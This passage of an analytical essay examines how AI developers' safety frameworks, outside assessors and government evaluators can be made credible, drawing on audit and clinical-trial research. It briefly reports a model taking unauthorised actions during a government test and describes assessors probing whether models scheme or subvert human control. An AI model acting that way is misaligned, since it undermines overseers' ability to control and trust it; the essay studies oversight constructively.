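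In late January 1968 the enemy attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive, which shocked a public that had heard months of optimistic reports. The CIA reopened the argument that spring and pressed for higher figures, but the military would not agree. The estimate had included many of the attackers, so Tet did not prove Adams's total. Adams complained to the CIA's inspector general, left the agency in 1973 and published his charges in 1975. When CBS broadcast them in a documentary in 1982, Westmoreland sued for $120 million. He dropped the suit in 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury, and CBS paid him nothing.

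Adams's objection reached Helms, so it earns the second of the four grades, but it did not change the 1967 estimate, which stayed as the command wanted it. A rule about definitions might have done more. If the agencies had agreed in advance to publish totals under both the old and the new definition whenever one changed, readers would have seen the count go up. AI testers could adopt the same rule for benchmarks. If a team drops a group of tasks after the model does well on them, it may have found real flaws in those tasks, and it can show this by publishing the score with and without them.

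### What changes when researchers commit in advance

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the measure by which the researchers judge the treatment, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The researchers had registered all of the later trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

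Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials, not far from the earlier rate.

However, anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons, because about the same share of trials used a placebo before and after (60% and 64%). Drug companies were involved in 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have made the results more favorable, if it had any effect. A shortage of promising new heart drugs is harder to rule out. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, the year the registration website opened, so their researchers cannot have registered there before starting.

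Psychologists have a stricter procedure, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They cautiously suggest that registered reports suffer less from false positives and from failures going unpublished.

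Researchers were not randomly assigned to a format, and some may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. That could explain part of the gap, but the 96% success rate is suspicious even on its own. Even if every hypothesis were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only about 80% of the papers would report success.

The researchers in both comparisons were mostly hoping for a positive finding. A company that hopes to rule out a dangerous capability wants a negative one, and careless testing is enough to produce it. Registering the measure would therefore protect an AI evaluation less than it protects a drug trial, unless the plan also specifies how hard the testers must try.

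### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI developers have to a registered plan, but most are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Companies tended to use phrases such as "may consider" for their most serious decisions, including whether to pause development. Some had weakened commitments without recording what had changed and why. The scores depend partly on the scorers' judgement, and they measure written promises, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

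OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then combines the test scores with other evidence in what the company calls a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations. The group needs some discretion because a leaked answer key can make a score meaningless, but that discretion also leaves its judgment open to pressure.

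Another clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival developer releases a model with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two threshold levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Writing such conditions in advance is much better than improvising them during a race. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. And if every company promises only to be safer than the least careful one, that company effectively sets the standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

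Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a continuation of its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many readers believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher but kept a higher one for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

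Anthropic (2026) defended the revision partly by saying it had learned how hard thresholds are to apply. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models appeared before they finished. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in under five months. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

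Another argument for the change came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes this as evidence that companies should not judge themselves, though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

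The admission is credible because it did not help the company, and it shows a drawback of strict thresholds: the more a result would force a company to do, the more its staff will want to avoid that result. Anthropic reduced this pressure by making the result matter less. Its staff may now find it easier to report honestly that a model is dangerous, but its leaders may also find it easier to release the model anyway. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to support it. They thought an open admission was better than a promise the company would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports, though they noted that Anthropic would still largely evaluate itself.

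Anthropic is probably right that nobody can write good thresholds for models several generations away. That is a weaker excuse for going into next month's evaluation without fixed thresholds, because the testers already have the model and know which tests they can run. Companies should revise thresholds as they learn, but a revision should normally apply to the next model. If a company must change a rule while testing a model, it can publish the result under both versions, as the agencies could have done in 1967.

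### Disputes over wording and versions

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. Its framework lists safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as a requirement for large-scale internal use of such a model. According to Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

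The critics have the better reading. OpenAI's column of required safeguards doesn't make long-range autonomy a condition. OpenAI mentions it beside the requirement, in the column that describes the risk. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model reaches High in any tracked category. Even on OpenAI's reading, a requirement that depends on an ability nobody can yet measure needs a rule for what to do until it can be measured.

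Google's dispute was about which model it had tested. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. When asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had also run further safety evaluations and that these had shown the launch to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on this new model. This is unconfirmed, but Google could have prevented the argument by publishing the exact version it tested and the date.

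A precise threshold can still leave room for argument if the developer doesn't specify which models it covers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, but it did not write down which models the limit covered. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not cover coding models. One of its later models scored 49%, just under the limit.

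No independent body settles such disputes before a release. A California law, SB 53, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

### Testing in days

In July 2026, some outside testers said that developers were giving them days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, attributed these limits to companies giving access voluntarily. Testers have an interest in asking for more access, but the limits they describe are specific enough for a developer to confirm or deny. A year earlier, The Decoder relayed reports that OpenAI had significantly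 shortened its own safety reviews since GPT-4.

OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by calling for automated tests that can keep up with the company's more frequent releases, with slower investigations from time to time to check them. Automation can make a test shorter without making it worse. But nobody can speed up a trial in which people learn laboratory skills, and even automated tests need enough access to the model. Suppose the invented network test takes three hours per attempt. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks take 600 hours, which is five days if testers can run five attempts at once and 25 days if they can run only one. So a plan that sets the number of days for testing can still fail if it doesn't account for usage limits.

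Outside testers can ask for a minimum testing period in their contracts. If a developer cuts that period short, the result should be reported as "incomplete", and the developer should not count it towards ruling out a dangerous capability.

### When an assessment held a model back

Assessments have constrained developers, sometimes even when no threshold had been set. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their own software, because of a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. The assessment changed a decision, which is the highest of the four grades, but Anthropic's policy contained no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company was free to decide otherwise.

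The alarm had a basis, though a sceptic could suspect a marketing motive. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction on models of this power was brief. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards.

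OpenAI's case is a better test of advance commitment because it involved a published threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It judged Astra by the two criteria it had published in April 2025, one of which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had before committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

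OpenAI also paused training, but the Astra assessment was only part of the reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. It gave two reasons, the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) placed the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had played no part. OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September, four days after restarting the large run, so the rating cannot have caused the pause, though the earlier failure to rule out that rating probably helped to prolong it.

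The company's framework was less clear about what should follow. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If it only expected a model to become Critical, it required extra safeguards during development. OpenAI did not say in advance which rule applied when it could not rule out that a model was Critical. It continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models might have already crossed the Critical line.

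OpenAI had also left the safeguards for a Critical model largely unspecified until it needed them. It had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI therefore kept the threshold fixed but decided what safeguards would meet it while the model's release was on hold. It then judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger refusals, isolated development systems and monitoring of the model's actions. These measures are substantial, and the delay and the monitoring were both a burden on OpenAI. But an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have set a higher standard if it had done so a year earlier.

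Anthropic's decisions that summer were also hard to predict. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test. The statements may be compatible, since they concerned different models, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the pause from its policy. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Adler called such pauses a good first step but said developers needed to slow down in ways others could predict and verify. Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable way of coordinating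 its pace as soon as possible.

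## Choosing who tests, who pays and who may publish

A developer that fixes its test plan in advance may still run the tests, interpret the results and write the report by itself. Companies have therefore begun to bring in outside assessors and to call them independent, but the word covers several separate arrangements. For example, an assessor may refuse a developer's money and still need its permission to publish. It helps to ask six questions:

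- Who selects the assessor?
- Who pays?
- Who decides what the assessor examines?
- What can the assessor see, and whom can they talk to?
- Who can block or redact the report?
- Who can end the arrangement?

Researchers have studied some of these questions in other professions, though no study separates all six.

### Factory inspections in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence comes from pollution audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors, who reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned 233 of 473 factories at random to a new system for two years and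 kept the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every flagged factory was over the limit, 52 of every 93 clean reports were false. The audits therefore gave the regulator almost no information, since a clean report lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

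The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. Their character and training didn't change from one factory to the next, so the terms of the work must have made the difference.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Auditors may have become honest because no factory could drop them, or because they expected an engineer to check their readings. An AI company that adopted only central payment would be relying on a measure that nobody tested alone.

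Factory emissions are also easier to remeasure than the risk of a catastrophe. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, but no instrument measures catastrophic risk. The Gujarat result therefore applies best to tests that a second team can rerun, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks, and less well to an overall judgement that a model's risk is low.

### Experts who think that one side hired them

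Experts can also favour a client when they have no hope of further business. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files, telling some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest gap was about 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The gaps were generally larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judging qualities such as remorse, than on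 a scale that relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

The researchers paid both groups and assigned the sides at random, so neither the money nor a lawyer's search for a sympathetic expert can explain the gap. This design isolates the effect of working for a side better than the Gujarat experiment does. But each expert met a lawyer from their assigned side, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from believing they worked for that side and how much came from the conversation. The study had no neutral group, so we also don't know whether one side's experts shifted more than the other's.

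Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that financial auditors are biased in much the same way and mostly don't notice. In their account, auditors who hope to keep a client, sell it other services or perhaps work for it one day give way in small steps, each of which seems defensible. If this is right, threatening to punish dishonesty will do little, because biased auditors think they are being honest. The paper presents a theory based on earlier research, so it can't show how much each of these incentives matters.

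An experiment from the same group of researchers gives the theory some support. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes how 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, even though they had no real client to lose.

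Who pays probably matters as well. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds in those years. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's started charging companies in 1974. Nobody randomised this change, so something else may have altered the ratings, but comparing the same bonds rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Moody's rated better companies.

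An AI assessor who takes no money from the developer avoids one source of bias, but may still come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. The risk is higher for embedded evaluators, who work beside those staff for months.

### What the companies pledged in September 2026

The arguments for embedding evaluators are nevertheless strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who receives only the model can't examine the monitoring or procedures.

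In September 2026, after the break-in, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic was committing to this immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

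Anthropic made a second pledge when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge is much easier to keep than the first, because a company can work with an auditor without showing them very much.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic had already been sharing unpublished material with METR, a nonprofit. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company shared an unredacted version of its argument about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR reviewed a version from 11 February and another it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. In May, METR (2026) published an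 original and an updated review of a section on automated research in another Anthropic report.

This sequence suggests that an outside reviewer led Anthropic to improve its written case, which would be a modest example of the highest of the four grades. But a company can revise a document far more easily than it can delay a model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. METR published the review on 20 October, but had engaged the reviewers on these older terms, before Anthropic announced better ones. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

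That disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic did not censor this review. It is weaker evidence that the veto was harmless, because reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before submitting it, perhaps without realising. A veto would also be far more dangerous if the developer could use it secretly, because readers would then see only favourable reviews, just as they see only clean reports when a developer suppresses warnings.

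On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. The company kept the right to redact non-public information.

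METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

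Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It had also said in October that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. These are serious reasons, since a detailed account of how a company accelerated its research might help a less careful rival do the same. But the information that would help a rival most may also be the best evidence of danger, so even honest redaction can remove the most important part of a warning.

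METR could still disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with a preferred conclusion would rather have kept that doubt private, so the fact that METR published it counts in favour of the new terms. But the review came out in November, much too late to affect decisions about the July models.

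A month before Anthropic announced the new terms, Gyges wrote that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

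METR has disagreed publicly, which is evidence against the idea that these ties make it useless. But Anthropic could still revoke the permission METR's staff need to do their work, and nobody can see which criticisms they might make if they didn't need it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Most of their work concerns whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them, rather than what the models can do. But the same contract terms would matter to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

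The agreements differ in who sets the scope. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping a developer fix its models is useful, but a firm that writes mainly for the developer may not answer the questions the public would ask.

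Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

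The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so the public may learn least about the kind of situation that prompted the pledges. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there. A warning could therefore reach people with authority, the second of the four grades, even if the public never saw it.

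Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will ask whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

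A separate rule governs what Apollo learns from OpenAI's staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team turned off a monitor during a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish what the engineer said.

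Such a rule has a fair reason behind it, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But staff conversations are most valuable when the logs are missing or nobody thought to look at them, and in those cases the company decides whether the public hears the claim. Employees may be cautious anyway after OpenAI dismissed three researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing.

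OpenAI also limits who can speak to the assessors. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks talking to employees helps assessors find their blind spots.

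| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | What the developer can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic on older terms | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, almost as a company risk assessor can | Non-public information; METR may disclose that redactions affected its findings |
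| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training records; conversations with pre-approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence; unconfirmed statements by staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information; all results about internal-only models |

Anthropic has come fairly close to its September pledge on access, at least for one assessor, but OpenAI has not. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would struggle to do their job. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met the White House Accord while falling short of Altman's stronger promise. He also credits the company for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to choose any.

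OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also noted that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. A company has good reason to start cautiously when it gives outsiders access to its most sensitive systems. That would have justified promising less in September, but the access was still too limited to count as employee-like.

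In September OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies such a period because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. The contract should set the length of this period in advance. Otherwise a developer can delay publication of an unwelcome finding until the model has been on sale for months.

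By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended, and objected to an attempt to influence decisions during talks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale sided with Apollo, saying the access was too narrow to assess the agreed claims. Apollo had already said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

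The two sides may honestly have understood the agreement differently. OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models and training records, a word that doesn't specify who selects them. A better agreement would list the training runs, types of record and groups of staff for each question. Apollo can still publish the limits it encounters, so the dispute may end with a report that leaves some of its questions unanswered. That would be far better than a report that ruled out a danger on too little evidence.

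### Common terms, pooled money and the law

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. If several evaluators report against it, readers can compare their contracts without having to interpret each announcement. But an evaluator can comply with AEF-1 despite lacking important access, as long as it discloses this, so readers need to check which conditions it met.

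Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has proposed going further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Grading audits this way would stop a company from presenting a brief look at a few documents as equivalent to months of investigation.

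Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, worries that talk of audits is premature. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but AI developers rarely make structured claims that anyone can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that the field can develop standards. This is a good argument against treating an auditor's approval as proof of safety, but a less persuasive one for delaying audits, because outsiders can already verify simpler facts, such as which model a company tested and whether it followed its own plan.

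None of these proposals by itself settles who pays. Philanthropists can fund assessors in place of the developer, but the assessors then depend on donors, who may also prefer certain conclusions. A pool could reduce both problems. Each developer would pay a fixed amount into it, and an outside body would use the money to hire assessors, choosing by lot when several were qualified, and to pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. The Gujarat experiment supports this combination more strongly than any single part of it.

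The industry has pooled money before, but not to pay for assessments. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for research grants. A fund for assessments would need rules to stop its largest contributors from influencing who gets hired. Choosing assessors by lot would also be difficult while so few groups can do the work. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a biology test needs a specialist such as SecureBio, which also works with Anthropic.

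Legislators have approached outside checks in two ways. The first is to reward developers who accept them. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers voluntarily, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Supporters of this model call the certifiers independent verification organisations. Developers may choose whichever certifier asks the least of them, so the state would have to inspect the certifiers and withdraw approval from lax ones.

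The other approach is to require the checks. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the European Union, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, for example when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies may comply with the Act without following the code. The legal duties behind the code began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

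Illinois has taken up audits in SB 315. The effect of any audit statute will depend on who chooses the auditor and who pays. Gujarat's factories were legally required to get audits throughout the experiment, but under the old system most of the clean reports were false.

### Do the assessors lean towards finding danger?

A sceptic may worry that assessors will be too harsh on developers, rather than too kind, which has been the concern so far. Many people who test AI for catastrophic risks chose the work because they already thought those risks were serious. They often know one another, read the same arguments and compete for the same donors. Apollo exists largely to study models that scheme against their developers, and would have less to do if scheming proved a minor problem.

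The experiment with forensic experts makes this worry reasonable, since it found distortion towards severity as well as leniency. It doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers assigned people to a side for a single job and did not study the beliefs that people bring to their careers. Expertise and concern may also go together for reasons other than bias. Someone who studies bridge failures probably worries about bridges more than most people do, perhaps with good reason.

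METR's record gives the sceptic limited support. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, though it was more willing than the company to believe that the models had crossed a warning threshold. In 2025 it also published an experiment in which AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower, although the developers expected to work faster. A group that wanted to raise alarm about AI would have had little reason to publicise that result. However, these examples come from one organisation, and they can't show how it decides the cases it finds hardest to judge.

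Adding assessors won't help much if they share assumptions. Suppose each of three assessors has a 20% chance of calling a harmless model dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority will do so is about 10%. If one shared assumption causes all the errors, the chance stays at 20%, and the agreement of three organisations makes the mistake look better supported than it is. Choosing assessors by lot has the same weakness, because everyone in the pool may share the assumption.

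A developer could therefore include at least one competent assessor who doubts that the danger is serious. Before anyone sees the results, it could ask all the assessors to agree on the test and state what score would change their minds. They would then publish any remaining disagreement. The developer shouldn't be the only one choosing the doubter, since it would be tempted to pick somebody who always doubts. Anthropic has already hired the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. Accenture probably brings a different outlook, but as a commercial firm it may also have more reason to please its clients.

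## Keeping government evaluators independent of the officials they advise

Assessors paid by a government don't depend on a developer's fees, but officials can cut their budget, replace their director or classify their report. Intelligence analysts depend on officials in the same way, and have long argued about how closely they should work with them.

### Analysts who are ignored and analysts who please

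Sherman Kent, whom Curlee calls the founder of modern American analysis, held that analysts had to keep their distance from policymakers to stay objective. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, warned that analysts who don't know what officials are deciding will write papers that nobody reads. Officials ignore analysts who answer outdated questions, but analysts who see the same officials every day learn what pleases them. When Gates himself was nominated to lead the agency in 1991, former colleagues told the Senate that he had slanted work on the Soviet Union to suit his superiors. He denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

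Whether evaluators should work close to officials or far from them depends on how much damage a false reassurance does. Suppose an office reaches ten unwelcome findings a year. If it works far from officials, they read two of the ten, both intact. If it works close to them, they read nine, but the analysts have softened five of those. The close office delivers four honest warnings instead of two, but it also delivers five false reassurances, which could do a great deal of damage if the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

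The trade-off becomes less severe if officials can ask the questions but not control the answers. Curlee cites the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who compares the boundary to a semipermeable membrane that lets questions and information through freely. Testers at an AI testing body could take officials' questions and brief them every week, but officials would not edit the finding, decide whether to publish it after reading it, or dismiss the person who signed it.

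### Fixed terms, separate agencies and legal duties

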